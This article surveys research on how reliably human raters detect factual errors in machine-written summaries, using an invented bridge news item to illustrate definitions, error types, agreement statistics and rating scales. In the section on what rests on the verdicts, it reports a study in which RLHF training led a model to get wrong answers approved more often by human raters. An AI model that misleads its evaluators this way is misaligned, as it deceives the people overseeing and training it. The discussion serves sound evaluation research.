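# How reliable are human judges of factual errors in machine-written summaries?

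## What raters are asked to decide

Summaries written by language models usually read well whether or not they are accurate. To measure how often they are accurate, researchers and companies ask people to read each summary beside its source document and decide whether it contains a factual error. These people are called raters, or annotators in many papers. Some are crowd workers on an online platform, and others are trained staff or specialists in the subject. Researchers then report the percentage of summaries that raters judged to contain an error as a property of the model.

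Raters do a closely related job when a model backs a claim with a citation. They read the claim and the cited passage, and decide whether the passage alone is enough to establish the whole claim, a property called sufficiency. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test for systems that write research syntheses, uses an LLM judge, a language model in place of a human rater, to decide whether the references "sufficiently support all aspects of the claim".

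*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) applies one test to both summaries and cited claims. Raters decide whether an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where s is the statement being checked and P is its source, either the article being summarized or the passage cited. Raters checking a summary have to search the whole article for something that matches each statement, while those checking a citation are given the passage and have to notice what is missing from it.

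### A worked example

Take an invented news item:

> The Aldry road bridge over the Thames, Britain's longest river, reopened to cars on Monday after eleven weeks of repairs. The county council closed the bridge in March, when inspectors found cracks in two of its steel girders. The repairs cost £2.4 million, a fifth more than the council had budgeted. Buses still have to take a diversion while engineers test the new girders. In June the council will announce a date for their return.

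And a summary of it:

> (1) The Aldry bridge reopened to cars on Monday after eleven weeks of repairs. (2) The county council had closed it in March because of cracks in two steel girders. (3) The repairs cost £2.4 million, and buses will return to the bridge in June.

The third sentence is wrong. In June the council will only name a date for the return, which could fall in September. A hurried rater can easily pass the sentence, because the sum, the buses, the return and the month all appear in the passage, and only the link between the return and the month is false.

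Suppose a model cites the same news item for the claim that the Aldry repairs went over budget because the price of steel had risen. The item establishes that the repairs went over budget but contains nothing about steel prices, so it is insufficient evidence for the whole claim.

### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

"Factual error" can mean a failure of faithfulness or of factuality. Faithfulness is agreement with the source document, whether or not the source is true. Factuality is agreement with the world, which a rater has to check against outside evidence. Suppose the source passage says that the Thames is Britain's longest river and doesn't mention London. A summary that repeats this claim is faithful but not factual, since the Severn is longer. If the summary adds that the Thames flows through London, the addition is factual but unfaithful, since the passage doesn't support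 it.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", but no Conservative MP had that name. Researchers call both additions hallucinations, meaning content without support in the source, though only the wrong name would mislead a reader.

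Maynez and colleagues noted that the field had no consensus on whether raters should mark a true statement as an error when it is missing from the source. They thought additions from background knowledge acceptable if they were true and made the summary better. Honovich and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, a collection of eleven human-labelled datasets, required a text to be faithful to its source regardless of what is true in the world. They chose this rule because judging truth in general depends on what the judge knows, values and believes, while judging faithfulness requires only the two texts. The raters in the study by Maynez and colleagues, for example, judged faithfulness by reading an article and a one-sentence summary, but also needed Wikipedia and Google Search to judge factuality.

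In 2020, the choice of standard made only a moderate difference to the result. Maynez and colleagues tested four systems and found that 26.9% of the best system's summaries were faithful. Counting true additions as acceptable raised the figure to 34.7%, as more than nine in ten of that system's hallucinations were false. Current models have far more background knowledge, so a larger share of their additions may well be true, and the choice of standard may matter more now.

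The names are a poor guide to which standard a study used. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) treated the article as the "world" and checked the summary against it, so their "factuality" is faithfulness. Honovich and colleagues used "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms. It is safer to look at what the raters were given, because if they had only the source, they judged faithfulness.

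### When every part has to hold

Two of the three sentences about the Aldry bridge are right. Under the usual rule the summary fails anyway. The all-parts rule is that a summary is error-free only if every statement in it has support. Write 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one, and the verdict on the summary is the minimum of the sentence labels:

verdict = min(1, 1, 0) = 0

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) uses a three-sentence case like this one to show the alternative. The mean of the labels is 0.67, and a rater who goes by overall impression may well call such a summary faithful. Zhang and colleagues found signs that raters often do not apply the rule when asked for a single verdict.

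Pagnoni and colleagues had three raters judge each sentence in the context of the whole summary. If most of them found an error in any sentence, the summary counted as incorrect. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of words in it, even one shorter than a sentence, lacked support.

Failing a summary for a single error penalizes longer summaries, even when the error rate per sentence is the same. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an error, 14% of three-sentence summaries would fail, compared with 34% of eight-sentence summaries.

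Much of this research uses two collections of news articles and summaries, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries are about three sentences long and stay close to the article's wording, and some systems trained on them copy whole sentences. XSum pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence introductions by the journalists who wrote the articles, so a system has to reword heavily. These introductions often contain facts that the article lacks. Maynez and colleagues checked 500 of them, and 76.9% had at least one word that all three raters marked as unsupported.

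### One hundred verdicts

Raters make two kinds of mistakes. Suppose a rater judges 100 summaries like the one of the Aldry bridge, and we know whether each one is accurate.

| | Rater flags an error | Rater accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary contains an error | 12 | 8 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Summary is error-free | 4 (false alarms) | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The base rate is the true share of summaries with an error, here 20%. The flagged rate is the share that the rater marks, here 16%. Sensitivity is the share of erroneous summaries that the rater flags: 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of error-free summaries that the rater accepts: 76 of 80, or 95%. The four quantities are tied together:

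flagged rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

With the numbers above, 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.16.

A study that reports "16% of summaries contained an error" is usually reporting the flagged rate, the share of summaries that raters marked as containing an error. Here that rate is lower than the true error rate, but the same rater can also produce one that is too high. If this rater checks 1,000 summaries from a better model, of which only 20 contain an error, then with the same sensitivity and specificity the rater catches 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good ones. The flagged rate is 6.1%, three times the true rate of 2%, and about four in five flags are mistaken.

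The left-hand column of the table assumes that someone knows which summaries contain errors. In practice, researchers use a reference label, which they treat as the truth. In most studies this label also has a human source, such as experts, a more careful panel, or a curated answer key. When researchers have no reference label, they compare raters with one another, often using kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance.

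A missed error and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. After a false alarm, someone loses a few minutes rereading the summary, but after a missed error, someone may act on false information. False alarms are also more likely to be discovered, because people recheck what a rater has flagged and seldom recheck what a rater has passed. Sensitivity therefore matters most for a hospital or court that acts on individual summaries. In a study that only estimates an error rate, the two mistakes do equal damage because each shifts the count by one. When errors are rare, false alarms can make up most of the count.

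### What rests on the verdicts

Few organisations can afford to have people read everything that a model writes, so most large-scale checking falls to automatic graders. Developers choose among graders by how well they match human labels. Honovich and colleagues scored twelve automatic methods in this way, on datasets that people had labelled. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a grader can then rise in the ranking by sharing the raters' habits, including bad ones. A strict grader that catches the bus sentence loses a point if the human rater let it through. Some graders depend on human verdicts more directly still. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, an LLM judge that works from a pool of hallucination examples that people have annotated. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, is the practice of having a model answer from documents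 fetched for the purpose.)

Human verdicts also shape the models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they approve more likely. A rater who passes the bus sentence therefore rewards it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of a model's work before and after this kind of training. Raters had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts (the QuALITY test) and solutions to programming tasks (APPS). Training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the rate at which raters approved its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and by 18.3% on APPS. In the table's terms, training had unintentionally lowered the raters' sensitivity. False alarms distort training too, since a model that loses reward for correct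 details may learn to leave details out.

The third use is in research on oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and that mistakes people make under time pressure end up trained into the system. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans and deceptive conversations, to see whether people and models together catch more than either alone. They took reference answers only from datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, so up to one in ten of those answers may be wrong.

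Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a similar experiment on factuality at Google DeepMind. Their raters researched 1,918 sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini models, some with an AI assistant and some without. A verdict counted as correct if it matched a "golden" label from other, high-quality human raters, so a rater who was right would have been marked wrong if the golden label was mistaken.

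### One name, several rates

Published results often report a "hallucination rate", a term with no fixed meaning. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which tests factual knowledge without a source document, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The rate describes how a model behaves when it does not know the answer. A model with 90 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 5 refusals would have a rate of 50%, while one with 60 right, 4 wrong and 36 refusals would have a rate of 10%, although both gave almost the same number of wrong answers.

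Vectara, which sells tools for detecting hallucinations, uses "hallucination rate" to mean something much closer to the flagged rate. Models summarise a set of articles, a detector program scores each summary between 0 and 1 for faithfulness, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The calculation excludes refusals, so a model can lower its rate by declining the difficult articles. For that reason, Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

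In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the axis labeled "hallucination rate" shows both the share of claims that are incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. These were 12.7% and 22.0% for the older model o3, but 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, so no fixed factor converts one into the other.

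## Defining what counts as an error

Two studies that count errors the same way, on the same summaries, can still report very different rates if their raters follow different instructions. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) categorized 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries. About 14% of the sentences contradicted the source or had no basis in it. Another 8% could be confirmed only with outside knowledge, and 13% followed from the source but were not stated outright in it. A perfect rater would flag 14% of these sentences under lenient instructions, 22% if told to reject anything that needs outside knowledge, and 35% if told to accept only restatements of the source.

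Many studies leave such choices to the raters. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, noted that no standard existed for whether inferences, world knowledge and implied meanings count as factual. They did not think this mattered much because the models of the time seldom produced such cases, but these cases make up about one in five sentences in the sample of Ding and colleagues. Even in 2021, when Goyal and Durrett marked errors in the same 50 summaries, they agreed on what was an error only 74% of the time.

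Remarks outside the definition can also affect the result. Goyal and Durrett told their crowd workers that "most of the claims will be at least mildly incorrect". A worker who expects errors will probably look harder for them and mark doubtful cases as errors, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

### Seven types of error

Pagnoni and colleagues broke the question into smaller ones. Their raters first decided whether a sentence was faithful and, if it was not, named the type of error from a list of seven. The list draws on a linguistic theory in which a statement describes an event or state through a relation (usually a verb), the main participants, and circumstances such as time and place. Applied to the Aldry bridge, the types look like this:

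| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | What happened, or how the participants relate | The county council widened the bridge in March. |
| Entity | A main participant, or one of its attributes | The national government closed the bridge in March. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or a similar detail | The bridge reopened to cars on Friday. |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | Engineers are testing the new girders. In June they will announce a date for the buses' return. |
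| Discourse link | The order of events, or the connection between statements | Buses still have to take a diversion because the repairs went over budget. |
| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | The bridge carries 9,000 cars a day. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a checkable meaning | The girders reopened cracks the council Monday has. |

The original summary's claim that buses will return in June is a circumstance error, because June is the month of the announcement in the source. Another rater might call it a relation error, because announcing a date and returning are different events. Both raters would mark the sentence as wrong, so their disagreement about the type of error would not affect the error rate.

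Pagnoni and colleagues argue that naming types of error makes the yes-or-no verdict more objective, and their raters' majority verdicts did match an expert's closely. But they also trained and tested those raters, so the agreement cannot be attributed to the list of types alone. The list is also less helpful for borderline cases. "Out of article" covers whatever a reader cannot deduce from the source, but the definition sets no limit on how long or how uncertain a deduction may be. Misleading omissions have no type of their own. Raters labelled only about 1% of the errors "other", but this is weak evidence that the list is complete, since raters tend to find the errors that a list describes.

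### Borderline cases

In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues wrote examples of sentences that are hard to check against a source, and paired most of them with sentences that only look hard. Their examples cover most of the cases on which careful people disagree.

Inference is the most common of these. The Aldry repairs cost £2.4 million, a fifth more than the budget, so the budget was £2 million. A summary that gives the £2 million figure states something that must be true if the source is true, and drawing out consequences is part of summarizing. The practical argument for calling it an error is that raters cannot find the figure in the text, and one who takes a fifth off £2.4 million will get £1.92 million and reject a correct sentence. Conclusions that are only likely are more troublesome. Koupaee and colleagues describe a summary that concludes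 from a town's annual "street festival" that some streets will be closed. They call the deduction valid but hard to check. It isn't quite valid, since a festival on a pedestrian street wouldn't close any streets.

Raters with different backgrounds disagree about what counts as common knowledge. In one article used by Ding and colleagues, the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A rater who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would see a paraphrase, while other raters would see a new claim. The test by Rashkin and colleagues, which relies on an ordinary hearer, does not settle this case because ordinary hearers differ in what they know about golf. Maynez and colleagues would allow the addition, since it is true and makes the summary clearer. But a model that adds its own knowledge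 to a summary will sometimes add something false, and a reader cannot tell which statements came from the source.

Vague wording is seldom false. Koupaee and colleagues describe a study that found a 37% lower risk of diabetes among people who exercised. Its summary says that research suggests being active may have health benefits. This is accurate, but if raters always accept such sentences, a model can get a perfect score by saying very little. Ambiguous wording is a different problem because one of its meanings may be false. "The council will announce a date for the buses' return in June" is faithful if read as saying that the announcement will come in June, but unfaithful if read as saying that the buses will return then. Most people would assume the writer meant the correct reading. However, raters have just read the source and know which reading is correct, so they may not notice the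 one that would mislead someone who sees only the summary.

Some summaries add commentary. In another example from Koupaee and colleagues, a canvas painted entirely red sells for $3 million, and the summary calls it a "simplistic artwork" that fetched an "outrageously high price". A strict rater can object that readers will attribute this opinion to the source, while a lenient one can reply that an opinion isn't a factual claim and so can't be a factual error. Many evaluative words also summarize facts. Koupaee and colleagues accept "impressive" for an electric car that the source places in the top 1% for range and acceleration.

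A summary can also change the emphasis without adding anything. "Buses still cannot use the Aldry bridge, and its repair ran a fifth over budget" is accurate, but it may well mislead readers because it turns a story about a reopening into one about failure. Still, every summary has to select, and raters who can fail a summary for its emphasis will partly be recording their own taste. Raters have a clearer basis for judgment when a connecting word adds a claim. Koupaee and colleagues describe a city report that mentions a parking shortage in one section and a planned garage in another. The summary joins the two with "because", and a rater can check whether the source supports that connection.

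Omission is the hardest case to settle. A summary that says only "The Aldry bridge reopened on Monday" would send a bus passenger to the wrong stop, and the resulting false belief does as much harm as a false statement would. But every summary leaves things out, so a rater who may fail a summary for omission can fail any summary. Koupaee and colleagues tell LLM judges that leaving out even crucial details never makes a summary unfaithful, but they list missing context as a problem in their guidance for human annotators. Their example is a summary that reports an expert's hypothetical worst case as a plain warning.

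### A category for outside knowledge

Ding and colleagues tried to settle the question of common knowledge with definitions. In their scheme, the source document establishes a summary sentence if the sentence must be true whenever everything in the document is true. Outside knowledge means knowledge of the world and excludes knowledge of the language itself. Raters follow a decision tree to decide whether the sentence contains any fact, whether the document establishes or contradicts it, and whether the document and outside knowledge together establish it.

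| Category | Test | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Fact | s contains no factual content | Would you like to know more? | the remainder |
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in s | The repairs cost £2.4 million. | 63% |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no equivalent in D | The council had budgeted £2 million. | 13% |
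| Contradicting | D ⊨ not-s | Buses returned to the bridge on Monday. | about 3% |
| Fabricated | D establishes neither s nor not-s, and D and E together do not establish s | Buses will return to the bridge in June. | 11% |
| Out-Dependent | D does not establish s, but D and E together do | The bridge crosses the river that flows through London. | 8% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of s lead to different categories | The council will announce a date for the buses' return in June. | under 1% |

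The shares differ widely between models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest contradicting or fabricated sentences, at 3%, while GPT-5 had about 6% and the small model Qwen3-8B had 29%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest share of Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences, at 15% each. GPT-5's error rate is therefore about 21% if a study counts those two categories as errors and about 6% if it doesn't. The high share for these two models fits the suspicion that better models add more background knowledge to their summaries, much of it true.

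The definitions assume that the document is accurate. This does not hold for the Aldry item, which calls the Thames Britain's longest river. A summary that quietly corrected this to "second-longest" would be factually right but would contradict the document.

Ding and colleagues also had to make smaller rules that could change a verdict. For example, a summary must present an anonymous source's claim as uncertain, but it may state a named source's quoted claim as fact, which many newspaper editors would not allow.

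Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences, after training and a quiz on difficult cases. They recorded their intermediate decisions as well as the final label, and the software rejected inconsistent combinations. For an Out-Dependent sentence they had to cite a reliable web page, and for an unfaithful one they had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. A second annotator then reviewed each label. Finally, five LLM judges checked the sentences not labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, and if any judge's verdict differed from the label, the annotators reviewed it again.

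Ding and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed, so their evidence that the categories are objective is the precision of the definitions and the thoroughness of the review. They do show that agreement alone would prove little. In the older dataset they took their documents from, an article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary of it refers to the 2014 shortlist. All the original annotators accepted this as consistent with the article, although working out the year takes outside knowledge.

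### A label for ambiguity

Koupaee and colleagues use a broader category. They call a summary ambiguous if it has more than one correct interpretation, given the source, and those interpretations lead to different verdicts on its faithfulness. Professional linguists decided whether each of 770 sentences from meeting summaries was ambiguous, chose one of 16 types and described the problem in writing. Two experts then reviewed the answers and made the final decision, labelling 131 sentences (17%) as ambiguous.

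That is far above the rate of less than 1% that Ding and colleagues found. Meetings may be harder to summarize than the mostly written passages in their study, but much of the gap comes from how the two studies define ambiguity. Of the sentences that Koupaee and colleagues counted as ambiguous, 29% involved implicit reasoning and 34% involved context, such as when a summary merged separate topics. Ding and colleagues would usually place such sentences in one of their other categories. Only 29% concerned the meaning of the words, which is closer to what most people mean by ambiguity.

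The linguists often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous. Their kappa was about 0.40 at first and 0.73 after adjudication. Experts had already seen the first answers when they adjudicated, so two new readers would probably not agree as well.

When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, every LLM judge setup they tested agreed more closely with the human labels, missing fewer errors and raising fewer false alarms. They conclude that ambiguity had made the judges look worse than they were. They may be right, but removing any difficult sentences would raise the scores, even those with only one right answer. A fairer test would compare this with the effect of removing equally difficult sentences that are not ambiguous.

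### Rater mistakes and legitimate disagreement

A sceptic could say that a third category, "unclear", only hides disagreement. When two raters who would have split between "faithful" and "unfaithful" both choose "unclear", the agreement statistic rises, but we learn nothing more about the summary.

Koupaee and colleagues gave their annotators model cases of ambiguity. In one, a council increased library funding and postponed a decision on longer park hours, but the summary states that the council approved longer library hours. No plausible reading makes that summary faithful, so it isn't ambiguous by their own definition. However, the instructions asked annotators how easily a reader could check each sentence, and a false sentence that muddles the source can be hard to check. Anyone who leaves sentences labelled ambiguous out of an error count would therefore leave out a real error.

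A yes-or-no label mixes rater mistakes with legitimate disagreement, and the two need different remedies. A rater makes a mistake by giving a label that the source and the instructions rule out, such as accepting the claim that buses will return in June. Disagreement is legitimate when two raters both follow the instructions and still differ, because the sentence has two natural readings or the instructions do not cover the case. Training, more time or a second rater can reduce mistakes, but settling whether a summary may turn six green jackets into six Masters wins requires a written rule. Once that rule exists, a rater who breaks it has made a mistake.

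Researchers can test a third category by having raters assign it independently. If the raters choose the same sentences, the uncertainty lies in the text or the rules; otherwise, the category is another source of disagreement. On this test, the initial kappa of 0.40 in the study by Koupaee and colleagues is a partial success at best.

Summaries of stories leave a lot of room for interpretation. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) tested an alternative to yes-or-no verdicts on them, and agreement between annotators rose by 21 percentage points. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) studied a different task, in which annotators looked for persuasive appeals in commercial documents. It traced most of the unstable labels to a few criteria, which matched the points on which experts in the field disagreed. If the same is true of summaries, rewriting a few rules could remove much of the disagreement.

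### An instruction sheet

The instructions below are for a study of faithfulness with general readers in mind; a hospital might want a stricter rule on omission. Raters choose from four labels: "supported", "error", "outside knowledge" and "two readings". They must supply evidence to use either of the last two, which discourages them from choosing those labels to save time. Researchers should publish the share of each label so that readers who prefer another rule can recalculate the error rate.

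Judge each sentence against the article, in the context of the whole summary.

1. Accept a conclusion if it must be true whenever the article is true. If it is only likely, mark an error. "The council had budgeted £2 million" is supported. "The council will have to cut other spending" is an error.
2. If a sentence goes beyond the article but you can confirm it from a reliable source, mark it as outside knowledge and paste the link. "The bridge crosses the river that flows through London" gets this label. If you cannot confirm the addition, or if it contradicts the article, mark an error. "The bridge crosses Britain's second-longest river" is therefore an error, even though it is true.
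3. Accept vague wording if the article makes it true. "The repairs took several weeks" is supported. Wording that is stronger or more certain than the article is an error, as in "The repairs took most of the year".
4. Mark two readings only if you can write out both, one supported and one not, and neither is far-fetched. "The council will announce a date for the buses' return in June" qualifies.
5. Treat an opinion as an error unless the article expresses it or contains a comparison that settles it. "The repairs were costlier than planned" is supported. "The council handled the repairs badly" is an error.
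6. Ignore the order of the facts and the space each one gets, but check words such as "because", "so" and "despite". "Buses still cannot use the bridge, although cars can" is supported. "Buses still cannot use the bridge because the repairs went over budget" is an error.
7. Mark an omission as an error only if it would lead a reader to believe something that the article contradicts, and write that belief down. "The Aldry bridge reopened on Monday" is an error if the summary nowhere mentions that buses are still on a diversion, because a reader would think they could cross. Leaving out the cost of the repairs is not an error.

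## Choosing the unit and the scale of judgement

After telling raters what counts as an error, researchers still have to decide how much text each judgement covers and what form the judgement takes. A rater can judge a whole summary, a sentence or a single claim, or mark the exact words that are wrong. The judgement can be a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or a ranking of several summaries of the same article. These choices can change the measured error rate even when the raters and the definition of an error stay the same.

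### From whole summaries to marked words

The third sentence of the Aldry summary gives the correct cost of the repairs but wrongly has the buses returning in June. A single verdict on the whole summary is quick to give but doesn't show the rater's reasons. A rater who rejects the summary may have spotted the bus error or wrongly objected to the cost. Sentence verdicts of 1, 1 and 0 narrow the problem to the third sentence, and separate verdicts on its two claims narrow it to the claim about the buses. Marking spans (stretches of words) can narrow it to "in June".

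Raters seldom mark the same spans, however. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 crowd workers mark errors in 496 short hotel blurbs written by a language model, with two workers per blurb. Their overlap, measured by F1 (0 for no shared marks, 1 for identical ones), was about 0.34 for blurbs with long source texts and 0.28 for those with short ones. It fell to 0.20 and 0.11 when a match also required the same error type. In-house experts then checked 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked whatever they could not quickly find in the source.

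Specialists do not necessarily do better. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a team in a hallucination-detection contest marked the English practice data by hand. Their average overlap with the official marks was 0.43, lower than that of any of their automatic systems, though they lacked the exact reference texts and may have followed different guidelines. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the F1 for agreement on categories of translation error was at most 0.36.

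Low overlap between the words two raters mark can exaggerate their disagreement. If one rater marks "in June" and another marks "buses will return to the bridge in June", they have found the same error but share only two words out of eight. Agreement on whole summaries can hide disagreement, because two raters may reject the same summary for different reasons. *HotelCheckSpan* (2026), a dataset of marked errors in hotel texts, contains examples of this.

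One solution is to collect spans but compare raters on whole summaries. In *FaithBench* (2024), raters graded each span as benign, questionable or unwanted, and the worst grade became the summary's label. This is the all-parts rule with degrees of severity. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.68 with two labels, acceptable and unwanted, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third.

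### One rating or many clause verdicts

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people evaluate the long summaries, and 37 of those asked for a judgement of the whole text. Krishna and colleagues then had raters judge 120 summaries both as a whole and in smaller units, to see whether the smaller units worked better. The summaries were of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, and averaged a little over 200 words.

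For the whole-summary method, three raters scored the faithfulness of each summary, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. For the clause method, three raters gave a yes-or-no verdict on each clause, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses they accepted. Krishna and colleagues put all scores on a 100-point scale and measured how much the three raters' scores for the same summary varied. The standard deviation was lower with clause verdicts, at 6.8 instead of 18.5 for the stories and 7.3 instead of 11.8 for the articles. The difference was smaller, 9.3 instead of 11.7, for another set of article summaries in which the models could not copy long phrases. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

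Smaller units probably did help, but arithmetic accounts for part of the drop. An average of many yes-or-no verdicts varies less than a single rating, even if the raters are no more careful. Suppose one rater wrongly rejects only the third of 20 clauses and another only the tenth. Both score the summary 95, so their scores match even though they disagree about two clauses. The two methods also used different raters. Those who judged clauses had first scored at least 85% on a test with planted errors, while the whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier study. Agreement on individual clauses is more informative. All three raters gave the same verdict on 82% of clauses in the story summaries and 74% in the article summaries, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

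Averaging also departs from the all-parts rule, under which one bad clause fails the whole summary. A summary with 19 good clauses out of 20 fails that rule but scores 95, close to a perfect 100. We therefore can't infer from a small spread in average scores how often raters would agree that a summary contains an error.

In a separate test with planted errors, raters took a median of 41 seconds to judge each clause, and 116 seconds for each of the first five, while they were still getting to know the source. At 41 seconds each, 20 clauses take one rater about 14 minutes. Highlighting the relevant source sentences sped up the first clauses, but automatic highlights saved no time overall, and accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%.

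Krishna and colleagues also tried giving each rater a random half of the clauses. The summaries ranked in a similar order to that from the full set, with a Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings) of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. This shortcut suits average scores better than the all-parts rule, because if only one clause is wrong, a rater who sees half of them has an even chance of never reading it. They recognized this problem for summaries with few errors but considered it unimportant because the systems of the time made so many, though it matters more for a model that rarely makes one.

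### Ratings and rankings

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared four scales. The study used 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, each summarised by four systems, and three crowd workers judged each summary. Workers rated the summaries from 1 to 5, rated them from 1 to 10, or picked the most and least faithful of the four (best-worst scaling). In a fourth version, they also scored how far apart the best and worst were.

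The table gives alpha, which measures agreement on individual summaries, and split-half reliability, which is the correlation between the results from two halves of the annotations. If split-half reliability is high, a repeat of the study would probably rank the systems similarly.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
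| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with distance | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Ranking helped most on CNN/DailyMail, where workers gave most summaries a 4 or 5 and the ratings hardly separated the systems. The systems differed more on XSum, and every method produced a reliable ranking. This was fairly easy to achieve because there were only four systems and one was clearly the worst. Agreement on individual summaries was poor with every method.

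Tang and colleagues also found that the three workers' answers on CNN/DailyMail differed for 75% of summaries with best-worst scaling and 88% with five-point ratings. Best-worst scaling offers fewer ways to differ, so workers answering at random would have differed on 84% of summaries, compared with 96% for five-point ratings. Both methods therefore improved on chance by less than ten percentage points. In an earlier version of the study, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) also tested whether individual workers were consistent. When 43 workers repeated their task after a week, 39% of the best-worst rankings changed.

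Best-worst scaling is useful for choosing between models, but it cannot produce an error rate. A worker has to name a best and a worst summary even if all four are accurate or all four are wrong.

To turn ratings into an error rate, researchers must choose a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers did this for SummEval, a set of news summaries rated from 1 to 5, by counting a summary as faithful only if every rater gave it a 5. A single 4 therefore counts as an error, even if the rater had no particular mistake in mind. With a yes-or-no question, researchers don't have to guess which ratings indicate an error. Tang and colleagues did not test yes-or-no questions, so their results don't show that ratings or rankings are more reliable than yes-or-no verdicts.

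### Do raters accept summaries that are mostly right?

A yes-or-no verdict on a whole summary depends on how strict the rater is. Zhang and colleagues suspected that raters accept summaries in which most sentences are right, a tendency they call averaging bias. A rater with this bias judges a summary by the mean of its sentence verdicts (0.67 for the Aldry summary) instead of the minimum (0).

To test this, they collected sentence verdicts from five open LLM judges with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on four benchmarks that already had human labels. AggreFact-CNN has 1,017 news summaries, AggreFact-Other has 644 items that are mostly answers to questions, DiverSumm has 563 summaries of longer texts such as reports and meetings, and HaluEval has 20,000 news summaries. For each judge and benchmark, they checked whether the minimum or the mean of the judge's sentence verdicts correlated more closely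 with the human labels.

If raters followed the all-parts rule and the judge were perfect, the minimum would match the human labels exactly. A judge's mistakes weaken the minimum more than the mean, because one false flag turns the minimum to 0. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the minimum still correlates better than the mean with strict raters' labels as long as the judge errs on few enough sentences. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% for AggreFact-Other and 50% for the other two benchmarks. They checked the judges against their own labels for 100 summaries and estimated error rates of 10% to 29%, each below the limit for its benchmark.

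Each cell gives the correlation with the minimum first and with the mean second.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
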